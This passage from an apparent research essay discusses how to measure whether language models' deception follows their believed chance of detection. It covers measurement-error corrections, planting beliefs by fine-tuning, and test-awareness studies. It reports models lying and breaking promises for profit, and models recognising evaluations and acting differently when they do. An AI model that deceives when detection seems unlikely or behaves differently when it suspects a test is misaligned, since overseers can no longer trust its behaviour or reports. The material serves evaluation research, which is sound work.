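A researcher can check calibration by mixing in scenarios where the setup fixes the chance of detection. The prompt might explain that a computer picks three reports in ten at random for an audit, and that an audit finds every false figure. With π for the true probability, the researcher fits

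p̂ᵢ = a + bπᵢ + eᵢ

As before, a value of b below 1 means the scale is squeezed. We could estimate b to within about 0.10 from 100 answers, using items at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% and assuming the error of 0.15 from the running example.

The stated probability has to be the dependent variable, because noise in a dependent variable widens the scatter without biasing the slope. If b is 0.5 and the researcher instead regresses the true probabilities on the stated ones, the slope would be 2 without noise, but noise flattens it to 0.94, which makes a badly squeezed scale look almost perfect.

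Once the researcher knows b, they can multiply the estimated payoff slope by it to correct the estimate. When the answer scale was squeezed by half, using two belief answers as instruments for each other gave a slope of −2.0, and multiplying by 0.5 gives the correct value of −1.0. This correction assumes that the model squeezes its answers equally in the check items and in the deception scenarios.

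Items that state the odds are easy to pass, since the model can copy "30%" from the prompt. Showing it a record of earlier cases is a harder check, but even a careful reasoner shouldn't match the true rate exactly from such a record. Suppose the model starts out treating every rate as equally likely, then sees ten earlier lies, nine of which came to light. Its best estimate of the rate is 83%, not 90%. Over many such items, b would average 0.83 even if nothing distorted the answers, so the researcher should compare the answers with the best estimate from the evidence shown.

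Check items, like the forecasting studies, compare a model's answers with the facts, not with the model's beliefs. If the model believes the squeezed probabilities it reports, its payoff slope of −1.0 was already correct, and multiplying it by 0.5 wrongly halves it.

A model's choices can help show whether its beliefs are squeezed toward 50% or only its stated answers are. Suppose a model states 25% plus half the true probability, so that it says 30% when the truth is 10%, and the payoffs make lying worthwhile below 30%. If only its answers are squeezed, it should stop lying when the true probability reaches 30%. If its beliefs are squeezed, it should stop at 10%. If the payoffs instead make lying worthwhile below 70%, it should stop at 70% in the first case and 90% in the second. Running both versions matters because a model may not value the points as the prompt states them. A general reluctance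 to lie would lower both stopping points, whereas squeezed beliefs would lower the first and raise the second.

### When choices reveal more than the stated belief

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* offers two tests that require no assumption about what a model values. The *sufficiency* test checks whether a model's stated belief contains everything it knows about the outcome that bears on its decision. If it does, the action and the outcome should be independent given the stated belief. Suppose a model gives each of 200 patients a 30% chance of having a disease. If 45% of those it diagnoses turn out to have it, compared with 20% of those it clears, its choices contain information that its stated probability left out.

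The *monotonicity* test checks whether choices move in a consistent direction as the stated belief rises. With two options, the rate of one should never fall. With three options (diagnose, rule out or defer) it is less obvious what deferral should do, because that depends on the model's preferences. The test therefore looks for any set of preferences that would make sense of the pattern. Let q_a(p) be the share of cases with stated probability p in which the model takes action a, and let d_a be how much more that action is worth when the patient is ill than when the patient is healthy. Then

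Σ q_a(p) d_a

summed over the actions, should not fall as p rises. The researchers sorted the stated probabilities into five equal groups and searched for values of d that made the sum rise at every step where the choices changed. If no values can even keep it from falling, the choices are inconsistent with the stated beliefs under any preferences the method allows.

Both conditions hold for many kinds of imperfect decision makers, including those who maximise expected value but make random errors. Sufficiency also holds for agents who weigh losses more heavily than gains or distort probabilities in a regular way, as long as everything they know about the outcome affects their choices only through their belief.

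The researchers applied the tests to the same four language models and four medical settings that Yamin and colleagues used, with 200 cases in each setting. All 16 combinations of model and setting failed the sufficiency test. To measure how badly, the researchers predicted each patient's true condition from the stated belief alone, and then from the belief and the model's choice together.

| Setting | Average reduction in prediction error from adding the choice | Models whose choices were strictly monotone |
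|---|---|---|
| Structural heart disease | 16.3% | 3 of 4 |
| Infant crying | 5.2% | 4 of 4 |
| Childhood fever | 2.1% | 2 of 4 |
| Diabetes | 7.7% | 0 of 4 |

The reduction was clearly above zero in only 8 of the 16 combinations. It averaged 15% for Llama and 5 to 6% for the other models, and Llama accounts for nearly all of the diabetes figure. Only Llama in the fever cases clearly violated monotonicity. The remaining six combinations were compatible with choices that never moved the wrong way but sometimes didn't move.

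Reporting noise alone would produce a sufficiency failure, even if the model concealed nothing. The paper instead interprets such a failure as a sign that the model knows more than it says. Suppose the decisive model again has a threshold of 45%, beliefs averaging 45% and the noise of the running example, and that its latent beliefs about whether an auditor will check each report are perfectly calibrated. Among the cases where it states 45%, an auditor would check about 38% of the reports in which it lies and 52% of those in which it is honest. The model's choice predicts the audit because it follows the latent belief, which the noisy stated belief only partly captures. Averaging more answers should shrink a failure caused by noise but not one caused by withheld information.

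All the combinations still failed when the researchers recalibrated the stated beliefs with isotonic regression, which can stretch or squeeze a scale but can't reorder it. The models also had trouble with coherence, which requires the probability that a patient is ill to equal the average of the probabilities of illness given each possible value of a further clue, weighted by how likely each value is. They usually broke this rule by more than a statistical baseline did, and the models that did well on the tests of beliefs against choices did not necessarily do well on coherence.

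Passing the sufficiency test proves little. The paper gives the example of an agent that reports random probabilities and acts at random, which passes because its choices carry no information about the outcome and so add nothing to its reports. A more troubling case for payoff tests is a model that lies at a fixed rate because its character would lie, which also passes, whatever it says about detection. Strict monotonicity rules out both, since their choices don't change with their reports, but a flat relationship satisfies the weaker form of the condition. Even a model that passes both tests is only indistinguishable, on the cases tested, from some rational agent who holds the stated beliefs, and the paper accepts that a sophisticated deceiver could pass them too.

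To apply the sufficiency test to deception, the researcher also needs an outcome that can be observed whether or not the model lies. Whether a report is audited meets this requirement, but whether a lie is discovered does not, because honest runs contain no lie to discover. The scenario must also include information that predicts the audit. If a coin flip decides which reports are audited, the model's choices can't carry any information about the audit, so every model passes the test.

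### Bets, penalties and abstentions

Simpler comparisons have found large gaps between models' confidence and their actions. *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The researchers measured confidence both as the probability a model stated and as the probability it gave to the answer "true". They then told each model the market's probability, gave it some capital and asked it to bet. A model that thinks an event is 70% likely should bet on it if the market says 60%, and against it if the market says 80%.

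In every condition, each model bet on the side its belief favoured at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models often did so less than half the time. Most models could bet correctly on artificial problems such as a coin toss, so misunderstanding the task doesn't explain the mismatch between their beliefs and bets. Each model's bets were also consistent when Pal and colleagues changed the goal from maximising expected money to maximising the expected logarithm of money. The directions of a model's bets under the two goals correlated at about 85 to 90%.

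The design has a weakness, because the market's probability is evidence and the prompt called the market fair, so a sensible model should move its belief toward that probability. But moving part of the way wouldn't change which side to bet on, and a model that fully adopted the market's probability would have no reason to prefer either side. Random error only pushes agreement down toward 50%, so agreement clearly below 50% requires a systematic cause, such as a habit of betting on the favourite.

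In another experiment, the researchers told models that their answers were wrong and recorded whether the models defended them. A score of 1 meant that a model always defended its more confident answers more often, and −1 meant the reverse. GPT-4o averaged 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44. Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.89 on a set of factual questions when the researchers read its confidence from token probabilities, but 0.64 when they measured how often repeated samples agreed. Whether the model seemed to act on its confidence thus depended on how they measured confidence. Better calibration did not guarantee that confidence and action agreed more closely, and in some cases they agreed less. All seven models are now old, and Smolin and Wilder found that stronger models act more consistently on their beliefs.

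Wang, Zhou and colleagues used a setup closer to a payoff test in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026). A right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost λ points (here a penalty, not the reliability ratio) and declining to answer earned nothing. Answering raises the expected score if confidence is above λ/(1 + λ), which is about 91% for a penalty of 10. As the penalty rose from 0.1 to 100, neither the models' stated confidence nor how often they declined changed much. At penalties of 10 or more on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, the models' choices matched the policy implied by their stated confidence only 12 to 62% of the time.

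A high match percentage can reflect overconfidence rather than consistency, because a model that answers nearly everything matches the policy whenever it states very high confidence. DeepSeek-V3.2 in its thinking mode had the lowest calibration error of the ten models, at 47 percentage points, and also the lowest match, at 12%. Wang and colleagues report that every model would have scored better by following its stated confidence, and conclude that the models fail to use information they have. But declining every question would have scored zero, which is higher than all of those improved scores. The result is convincing evidence that the models ignored the penalty, but much weaker evidence that their stated confidence was worth following.

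Other evidence suggests that confidence does guide choices. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) first measured GPT-4o's confidence on 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then later asked the same questions with an option to abstain. When the earlier confidence was 0.1 higher, GPT-4o abstained about 12 percentage points less often. In all the models tested, confidence stated in words predicted abstention independently of confidence read from token probabilities, although it was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. So a less accurate measure of confidence can still capture something the model acts on.

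To test whether confidence causally affects abstention, the researchers altered the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B along a direction that separates high from low confidence. The model abstained 66.5% of the time at the strongest low-confidence setting and 7.0% at the strongest high-confidence setting. They attribute 67% of the effect to a change in confidence and 26% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a choice. This split is less informative than it seems because their measure of confidence includes the probability the model gives to the abstain option, which is very close to the choice itself. The link between earlier confidence and later abstention doesn't have this problem.

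Kumaran and colleagues also found a possible reason why such studies disagree. They told models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a given threshold. With the wording they used for GPT-4o, Gemma abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. They then tried 20 paraphrases, and 13 of them produced abstention above 80% when the threshold was 100%. A researcher with only the original wording might have concluded that Gemma doesn't act on its confidence. (For the main experiment they picked the paraphrase with the most abstention, so the Gemma results show what it does under favourable wording.)

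### Supplying the probability

Instead of asking what a model believes, a researcher could tell it the chance of detection and choose the number at random. If half the runs say 20% and the other half 60%, the payoff slope is

(average deception at 60% − average deception at 20%) / (average belief at 60% − average belief at 20%)

Random errors in the stated beliefs cancel out in the two averages, so they don't flatten the slope. The model also doesn't have to fully believe the number. If its average belief rises only from 28% to 52%, and deception falls from 56% to 32%, the slope is −24/24, or −1.0.

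The denominator, which is the change in the model's stated belief, can be wrong because the model can repeat a number without adopting it. If the model answers 20% and 60% when asked but acts on beliefs of 28% and 52%, the researcher divides the 24-point fall in deception by 40 and gets −0.6. Dividing by the 24-point change in the beliefs it acts on would give −1.

The number must also affect the choice only through the belief. Yamin and colleagues tested this in their medical decision tasks by putting each patient's true probability in the prompt. They predicted how much this would reduce the loss from the models' mistakes if each model kept the preferences implied by its earlier choices. The predictions correlated at −0.26 with the actual reductions. The correlation was 0.75 when the researchers used preferences fitted to the choices made with the true probability in the prompt.

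Some of that improvement is expected, because the refitted preferences come from the same choices whose results they predict. The negative sign may also not be meaningful, because the comparisons reuse the same models and settings. But if the number had changed only the models' beliefs, the correlation for the original prediction should have been clearly positive. The same method did reasonably well, with a correlation of 0.56, when the researchers instead specified the penalties for mistakes in the prompt.

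The supplied number therefore seems to have changed how the models decided as well as what they believed. Their reduced willingness to defer also suggested this. In a deception scenario, a stated risk might similarly lead the model to treat a story about a nervous trader as a calculation problem, or to suspect that it is being tested.

The error in a payoff test depends on which runs the researcher compares. Suppose the model believes detection is 40% likely when the prompt gives no number, and that including any number raises deception by 10 points. Telling the model that detection is 60% likely raises its belief by 20 points, which should lower deception by 20 points if the true slope is −1.0. Deception falls by only 10 points, so the estimated slope is −0.5. If every prompt contains a number and only its size varies, the 10 points cancel and the estimate is −1.0. However, that estimate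 describes how the model behaves when it is told the odds, and it may respond to them much more strongly then than when it has to judge them itself.

Economists shift people's beliefs in a similar way. They might ask people what inflation they expect, give a random group an official forecast, and compare what the groups later expect and buy. Some studies give everyone a figure and vary only which figure each person gets, for the same reason as above. Experiments with people have two advantages. First, researchers can safely assume that participants prefer more money to less, and can pay them according to their choices. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* points out that such an assumption is hard to justify for a language model, and that it is hard to give a model credible incentives in a simulation. Second, researchers can contact people again weeks later, when someone who merely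 echoed the forecast has probably forgotten it, whereas a model normally has the forecast in its context throughout the experiment.

A scenario can change a model's belief about its chance of detection through evidence, without stating a number. One version might mention that the auditors are months behind, and another that they have just hired extra staff. These details could also affect deception in other ways, so it would help to use several unrelated ones and compare how steeply deception changes with the believed chance of detection under each. If an audit backlog and a broken logging system give very different slopes, at least one of them probably affects deception in one of these other ways.

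### Implanting the belief by training

Researchers can also change a belief by fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on new text. In *synthetic document fine-tuning*, they generate thousands of articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat a claim as true, and train the model on them. The claim then doesn't have to appear in the prompt.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared fine-tuning a model to believe a claim with asserting the claim in a system prompt, mainly in Llama 3.3 70B. One false claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F. Both methods got the model to use such claims in related work, for instance when writing code for a smart oven. But models that had the claim only in their prompt often abandoned it when another model argued against it or when the researchers told them to reason from first principles.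 Fine-tuned models mostly kept it, unless it contradicted basic knowledge. A model that reasons at length about whether to lie may similarly question a risk of detection it has been given, so it may repeat the number when asked directly but abandon it when deciding.

A model can also use an implanted belief in some contexts but not in others. One model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when Slocum and colleagues asked it to criticise a text that stated it. Similarly, a model with an implanted belief about audits could use one version of it to answer a question about its beliefs and another to make a decision.

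Training a separate model for every claim takes a lot of compute. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model, Qwen3-8B, to believe whatever claim appears in a special tag in its prompt. In one test, the untrained model acted on a false claim in the tag in 30% of its responses, but it did so without citing the prompt as its source in only 8%. On simple questions about claims absent from the training data, the share of responses that used the claim without citing the prompt rose from 9% before training to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000.

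A model given a probability in its prompt may go along with it while attributing it to the prompt. Training can hide this behavior without removing it. Sutradhar and Roger added a training stage that rewarded the model for not mentioning the tag containing the claim, and they acknowledge that this may have taught the model to omit the source rather than to believe the claim. They also looked for words like "false" and "incorrect" in a readout of the model's internal activity. In the original model, these words appeared strongly for false claims in the tag, but in the trained model they appeared no more than for true ones. This supports the view that the trained model had stopped treating the claims as false.

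They don't claim this for facts about the model's own situation, such as whether anyone will check its report, because behaviour alone can't show whether the model believes these facts or just goes along with them. In preliminary trials with scenarios designed to draw out misbehaviour, the tag also did not clearly work better than ordinary text in the system prompt.

Both studies implanted claims that are either true or false, but a payoff test needs degrees of belief. A researcher might produce these by implanting frequencies, for example by training one model on documents in which a firm audits a fifth of its reports and another on documents in which the firm audits three fifths. Fine-tuning can also change a model in other ways. In Sutradhar and Roger's tests, training on a single false claim weakened the model's ability to tell real things from invented ones. Comparing the two fine-tuned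 models with each other, rather than with the original, would remove the side effects they share. But two training runs can differ by chance even on the same documents, and adding test cases would not average that difference away. The researcher would need to train several models at each audit rate and treat each training run, not each response, as the independent observation.

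## What a flat payoff slope does and does not show

Suppose the payoff test shows almost no relation between the stated chance of detection and lying. The fitted slope is −0.02 with a standard error of 0.08, so its 95% interval runs from about −0.18 to 0.14. How strongly this result supports the conclusion that the model ignores its payoffs depends on λ, the reliability ratio of the stated beliefs.

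With one answer per case, λ in the running example is 0.31, and dividing both ends of the interval by it gives −0.57 to 0.44. A true slope of −0.5 would therefore fit the data. A model with that slope would lie 20 percentage points less often if it thought detection was 60% likely instead of 20%, which is hardly indifference. (The result does rule out a slope of −1.0, because noise would have reduced that only to −0.31.)

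If the researcher had averaged twenty answers spread over five wordings, λ would be 0.79. The same fitted slope and standard error would then give an interval of −0.22 to 0.17. Averaged answers vary less than single ones, so reaching that standard error would take about 3,100 cases instead of 1,200. With 1,200 cases, the interval would be about −0.34 to 0.29, much narrower than the −0.57 to 0.44 from single answers.

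These calculations treat λ as known. If the researcher estimated it from 100 cases with two wordings each, λ could be as low as 0.12. The interval would then be −1.5 to 1.1, so the experiment would rule out very little.

### Setting an equivalence margin

To argue that a model is insensitive to payoffs, a researcher has to show that any slope is too small to matter. Before seeing the data, they have to choose the largest slope they would still call negligible, known as the equivalence margin. With a margin of 0.2, for example, a slope is negligible if a 50-point rise in the believed chance of detection changes the rate of lying by at most ten points. The right margin depends on the purpose. A developer who wants to know whether better monitoring would deter a model might need a smaller margin than someone comparing two explanations of its past behaviour.

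The margin applies to the latent belief, so the researcher compares the margin with the corrected interval. The usual test at the 5% level requires the 90% interval to lie entirely within the margin. For the null result above, the corrected 90% interval is −0.49 to 0.36 when λ is 0.31, which fails the test, and −0.19 to 0.14 when λ is 0.79, which just passes.

If the true slope is zero and the model deceives half the time, an 80% chance of passing such a test requires about 17,000 cases when λ is 0.31 and 6,800 when it is 0.79. Writing scenarios that differ more in how likely detection seems can reduce that number further. If latent beliefs had a standard deviation of 0.30 instead of 0.10, λ would be 0.80 with a single answer per case, and about 740 cases would be enough.

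### Bounds when λ is unknown

A researcher with only one answer per case can't estimate λ, but can still put limits on the slope if the error is classical. One limit is the ordinary fitted slope. The other comes from regressing stated belief on deception and turning the resulting line around:

direct slope = Cov(p̂, D) / Var(p̂)

reverse slope = Var(D) / Cov(p̂, D)

The direct regression assumes that the stated beliefs contain no error. The reverse regression assumes that belief fully determines deception, so that all the scatter is error in the stated beliefs. The true slope lies between their two estimates.

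In the running example, the bounds are −0.31 and −25. A slope of −25 would mean that one extra percentage point of risk lowers the rate of lying by 25 points. The range is this wide because each decision is recorded as a one or a zero, even when the model lies with a probability of 50%, and the reverse regression treats all the resulting scatter as error in the beliefs. Repeating the decision 50 times per case and using the rate of lying would narrow the bounds to −0.31 and −1.5, as long as nothing except belief makes the rate differ between cases.

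These bounds can't establish that a slope is flat. For the null result, they are −0.02 and about −385. The second is so far from zero because the reverse slope divides by a covariance close to zero. To put a useful upper limit on the model's sensitivity, the researcher needs some information about λ.

### Noise as a sign that no belief is in use

Correcting for noise makes sense only if there is a belief behind the noisy answers. Drerup, Enke and von Gaudecker (2014), in *Measurement Error in Subjective Expectations and the Empirical Content of Economic Models*, question whether investors always have such a belief. Someone who follows a relative's advice or a rule of thumb has little reason to keep a stable forecast of the stock market. If a survey asks for one, that person's answer may reflect little actual belief and may change the next time. Correcting the answers won't explain the person's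 investments, because the corrected belief didn't guide those investments either.

They tested this with 2,072 people in the Netherlands, who forecast the return on the Amsterdam share index twice, a month apart. The researchers combined the gap between the two forecasts with other signs of error, such as low confidence, into one index. A second index measured how attractive shares should be to each person, given factors such as their expected returns, attitude to risk and wealth. Among people with little error, the predicted chance of owning investments such as shares rose from just over 10% to 70% as shares became more attractive. Among people with a lot of error, it never rose above 30%.

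Ordinary attenuation would produce some of this pattern, since noisier answers predict choices less well. But it probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, because wealth was an important part of the attractiveness index, and noise in people's forecasts shouldn't weaken the effect of wealth.

The same argument applies to deception. A model playing a crooked trader may lie because crooked traders lie, without estimating the risk. If a researcher asks for the chance of detection, the model makes up a number. Unstable answers may therefore be a sign that the model is deceiving as part of a role, and a researcher who treated them as a measurement problem would dismiss that evidence.

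Correcting for noise can't create a slope where there is none, but it can mislead if the model uses its belief in some cases and not in others. Suppose latent beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.10 throughout, but the stated beliefs have an error of 0.05 in half the cases and 0.21 in the other half. If the model acts on its belief only in the half with the smaller error, with a slope of −1.0, correcting the pooled data gives a slope of −0.5, though the true slope is −1.0 in that half and 0 in the other.

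The researcher can check for this by correcting each half separately:

| | Steady answers | Unsteady answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted slope if the model always uses its belief | −0.80 | −0.19 |
| The same, corrected | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Fitted slope if the model uses its belief only where answers are steady | −0.80 | 0 |
| The same, corrected | −1.0 | 0 |

The uncorrected slope is flatter for the unsteady cases under both explanations, so a flatter slope alone can't distinguish between them. A study needs about 1,000 unsteady cases to have an 80% chance of telling a corrected slope of −1.0 from zero. The researcher should also use different answers to sort the cases than to estimate the slope, since using the same answers for both could bias the result.

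Another check is to add an innocent choice that depends on the same belief. For instance, the trader could spend some time preparing documents in case of an audit, which pays only if an audit is likely. After correction for noise, the explanations predict different patterns:

| Explanation | Answers to two wordings | Preparing for an audit | Lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model uses its belief but reports it noisily | Correlated | Follows the belief | Follows the belief |
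| The model has no usable belief about audits | Uncorrelated | Flat | Flat |
| The model has a usable belief that doesn't affect its lying | Correlated | Follows the belief | Flat |

The bottom row is the best evidence for enacted deception. The middle row is ambiguous, because the model may be acting out a character or may simply be bad at estimating the risk. (A model can also make up the same number every time, in which case its answers correlate but neither choice follows them.)

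A model's beliefs can also be unsteady when it has no dishonest character to play. In Smolin and Wilder's experiments, weaker models' choices were only loosely related to their inferred beliefs, even in kidney screening. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) found that models often fail to keep an unstated goal fixed over several turns of a guessing game, and that versions with enhanced reasoning were often worse. Noise is therefore weak evidence that a model is playing a deceptive character, at least for models like these.

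A flat slope is more informative for the strongest models. Smolin and Wilder fitted a formula that predicts these models' choices from their inferred beliefs, and it explained roughly 60 to 80% of the variance even in domains and decision framings left out of the fitting. If such a model's lying doesn't vary with its belief about detection, a general inability to act on beliefs is therefore a less likely explanation.

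Role-play is a further problem because the belief a model states may be its character's. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had models play historical figures such as Darwin and used the models' internal activity to estimate whether they represented various claims as true. Prompting changed what the models said but had little effect on this internal measure. In Llama 3.3 70B, fine-tuning on answers in character moved false claims that the figure would have believed only 5% of the way from "false" to "true", and a more intensive form of character training moved them 12%.

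These were claims about the world, and nobody seems to have run the same test on the risk of detection. If the result also holds there, a flat slope on the risk a character states wouldn't show that the model ignores its own estimate of that risk.

### Decisions that respond weakly to beliefs

A model may also have a clear belief and a real interest in the payoff, but not know how much difference the belief should make. Economists have studied this in people. In *Insensitive Investors*, Charles, Frydman and Kilic (2022) describe the result as a compromise between a default and the best choice as the person sees it:

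choice = (1 − x) × default + x × perceived best choice

The weight x is smaller when the decision is harder. It flattens the slope just as λ does, but its effect comes from the decision rather than the measurement. If x is 0.5, a slope that would otherwise be −1.0 becomes −0.5, and a λ of 0.31 flattens it further to −0.15. Dividing by λ recovers the −0.5, which correctly describes the behaviour, but the decision-maker may still care fully about the payoff.

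Charles and colleagues had participants watch a series of dividends, state what they expected the next one to be, and say what they would pay for it. When the expected dividend rose, the price rose only 63% as much. In another group, which received the first group's stated beliefs as the actual odds, the price rose 87% as much. Charles and colleagues conclude that measurement error can't fully explain the weak response, since the error should have been the same in both groups.

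Yang (2023) points out in *On the Decision-Relevance of Subjective Beliefs* that removing the reporting error could have raised the figure by itself, which weakens this argument. The researchers knew the second group's beliefs exactly because they had supplied them, but they had only reports from the first group. A payoff test that supplies the chance of detection is ambiguous in the same way if the slope gets steeper, but if the slope stays flat, noisy reporting is no longer a good explanation.

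Yang's own experiment deals with measurement error more directly. He asked 1,200 people what return they expected from American shares, how they would divide money between shares and a safe account, and how confident they would be in such a decision if they knew the expected return. The slope of investment on expected return was more than twice as steep for the more confident half. The difference remained when Yang used repeated answers to reduce the effect of noise in the stated beliefs. Making the link between returns and payment more complicated also flattened the slope.

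*Behavioral Attenuation* (Enke, Graeber and colleagues, 2025) looked for the same effect in about 30 experiments on decisions ranging from saving to effort at work. After each decision, participants estimated the probability that it was not their best one. In 93% of the experiments, less certain participants responded less to the quantity that should have mattered. On average, responsiveness fell by a third as the stated probability rose from 0 to 50%. Making the incentives ten times larger changed little.

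Something similar may happen in language models. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) studied agents in text-based grid worlds and concluded that some failures came from how the agents turned available information into action, not from missing information. Changes in the agents' beliefs did not consistently explain changes in their preferred actions.

If a model responds weakly to payoffs because it is unsure how to act, raising the stakes may not strengthen its response, but making the decision easier should. Enke and colleagues found that people responded more strongly near "simple points", such as a wage of zero, where the best choice is obvious. A payoff test can include simple points where detection is impossible, where it is certain, or where the lie achieves nothing. A model that is unsure how to weigh a 30% risk against a 50% one should still change its behaviour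 at these points, while a model that lies only because the character it is playing would lie should not. GPT-5 passed a test of this kind in the budget experiment, where it stopped inflating the figure once the figure no longer seemed to matter.

### Fear of exposure

Higher stakes can make a lie feel riskier as well as more profitable. In *Incentives and cheating*, Kajackaite and Gneezy (2017) had people roll a die in private and paid them if they reported a five. In a second version, the "mind game", participants first thought of a number and won if they reported that the die had matched it, which nobody could check. Each version had 75 participants for each prize, and honest reports would win about 17% of the time.

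| Prize | Reported wins, die game | Reported wins, mind game |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 25% | 32% |
| $5 | 29% | 47% |
| $20 | 33% | 41% |
| $50 | 23% | 49% |

Larger prizes had no significant effect in the die game but increased lying in the mind game. If nobody denied a real win, about 8% of the losers lied for $50 in the die game and 39% did so in the mind game. Kajackaite and Gneezy explain this with a simple rule, which says that a person lies if

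G − C − γf(G, p) > 0

Here G is the gain, C is the person's fixed dislike of lying, p is the believed chance of exposure, f is the fear of exposure and γ is how strongly the person feels that fear. The fear grows faster than the gain, so it can cancel the appeal of a larger prize. Someone who looked only at the die game might conclude that these people don't weigh the pros and cons of lying.

A language model could produce the same flat line by reasoning that a large gain will attract scrutiny. Suppose a lie loses L = 110 points if caught, and the gain from a successful lie rises from 90 to 190 points. If the model's estimate of the chance of detection rises from 30% to 53%, the expected gain from deceiving stays at about 30 points. A researcher can rule this out by measuring the model's estimates of both the chance of detection and the penalty at every level of the stakes, since the model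 may also expect harsher punishment for a bigger lie. Another option is to use a lie that nobody can check, as in the mind game.

Averages over several models can also hide opposite responses. In *SWE-DeceptionBench*, a 2026 benchmark of deception in software development, adding a reward raised the overall rate of active deception from 49.9% to 55.6% but lowered GLM-5.2's rate from 62.5% to 49.2%. The paper suggests that safety training against reward-based temptations may explain the drop. The reward may also have led GLM-5.2 to treat the request as suspicious.

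### Floors and ceilings

A model that almost always or almost never lies has little room to respond. On a logistic curve, the slope is proportional to r(1 − r), where r is the rate of lying. A model with a slope of −1.0 when it lies half the time would have a slope of only −0.19 at a rate of 95% and −0.08 at 2%, even though the log-odds of lying would change just as much with its belief. At 70%, the slope would still be −0.84. Both DeepSeek models in *DecepEval* deceived more than 70% of the time in every condition, so the size of any ceiling effect depends on how far above 70% they were.

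The problem is worst for decisive models. Suppose a model lies whenever it estimates the chance of detection at below 45%, and its estimates average 20% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. It lies in more than 99% of cases, and the best-fit line for its behaviour has a slope of about −0.18 even if the researcher measures its beliefs perfectly. That slope is within the equivalence margin of 0.2, so a model that decides entirely by payoffs could be classified as insensitive to them.

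The solution is to choose payoffs that put the threshold near the model's average belief. With L = 110, lowering the gain from 90 to 27.5 points would move this model's threshold to 20%. The model would then lie in about half the cases, and the slope would be about −4.0. A small pilot can show whether the lying rates are far enough from 0% and 100%.

### Suspicion that the scenario is a test

A model that thinks it is in a test may not believe that any of the stated consequences will happen. Let q be the probability it gives to being tested, and let T be what it expects to gain from deceiving if it is. Its overall expected gain is

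(1 − q)V + qT

If q is 0.8, ten extra points of V add only two points to this total, so the payoff slope is a fifth of what it would be if the model took the scenario at face value. Correcting for noise in the stated chance of detection does not correct this reduction. T can also push the model toward a floor if the model expects testers to punish deception, or toward a ceiling if the model thinks that nothing in a test matters.

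Higher stakes may also make a scenario less believable. Suppose T is −50, and the researcher raises V from 50 to 100 points. If this makes the story so dramatic that q rises from 0.3 to 0.6, the overall expected gain falls from 20 points to 10. The model would then lie less even though the stated reward for lying is higher.

Current models are good at recognising tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. The models rated a randomly chosen test transcript as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real one 76 to 89% of the time, depending on the model, and Claude Opus 4.6 did best. Because the models were asked, these figures don't show how often they would consider the question unprompted.

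The wording of the question also made a large difference here. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about the motivation behind transcripts from two benchmarks, it classified at most 5% of them as tests. When they asked where the same transcripts had come from, it classified more than 89% as tests. A researcher who wants to include q in a payoff test therefore has to ask about it in several ways, as with any other elicited belief.

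Reading the model's reasoning is not a good substitute. *Value Leakage*, a 2026 study that included a betting task, found clear signs of test awareness in 5.1% of Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning texts and weak signs in another 53%. In summaries of the reasoning, the figures were 2.6% and 29%. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models very rarely mentioned being tested during its tasks, but says they likely sometimes noticed without mentioning it.

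Noticing a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that spontaneously mentioned a test also refused more requests and got higher safety scores. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one in which these remarks had little effect on behaviour. Experiments that alter a model's internal activity give better evidence of cause and effect. In one, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic suppressed that model's internal signs of test awareness. Some kinds of misaligned behaviour increased modestly, and other results changed little.

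A model may be especially likely to recognise a payoff test because the test repeats one story with different numbers. Anthropic withheld full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 from three families of extreme scenarios, including blackmail, and Simon Willison quotes its explanation. The model often said that it was being tested, and Anthropic expected that it also recognised the test when it didn't say so, because the suite consisted of many variants of three stories. A payoff test would be more convincing if it used several unrelated stories and gave similar slopes in those that the model finds realistic. The audit-preparation choice also helps, since a model that thinks the whole scenario is unreal has no reason to prepare for an audit.

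### What a steep slope leaves open

A steep slope is good evidence that payoffs affect lying, but a model playing a payoff-seeking character would produce one too. The researcher can test for this by changing the character's attitude while keeping the payoffs and the chance of detection the same. If the slope is steep for a greedy trader and flat for a careless one, the character description explains much of the response. If the slope is similar for both characters and for a prompt with no character, an instrumental motive becomes more likely. The goal may still come from the prompt, as the mission to prioritise US interests did in the budget experiment, so this result doesn't show that the model would pursue that goal elsewhere.

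A model can also respond to payoffs without trying to mislead anyone. In the promise-breaking games of Shi and colleagues, most of the models broke promises for profit with no sign in their reasoning that they recognised this. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning texts can leave things out, but a model may simply choose the most profitable action and pay no attention to the promise. Its rate of broken promises would then have a steep payoff slope even though the other players' false beliefs played no part in its choice. To show that the model lies *in order to* mislead, a researcher has to change whether being believed is useful while keeping the other payoffs fixed, as Taylor and Bergen did by delivering the message after the other player had moved.
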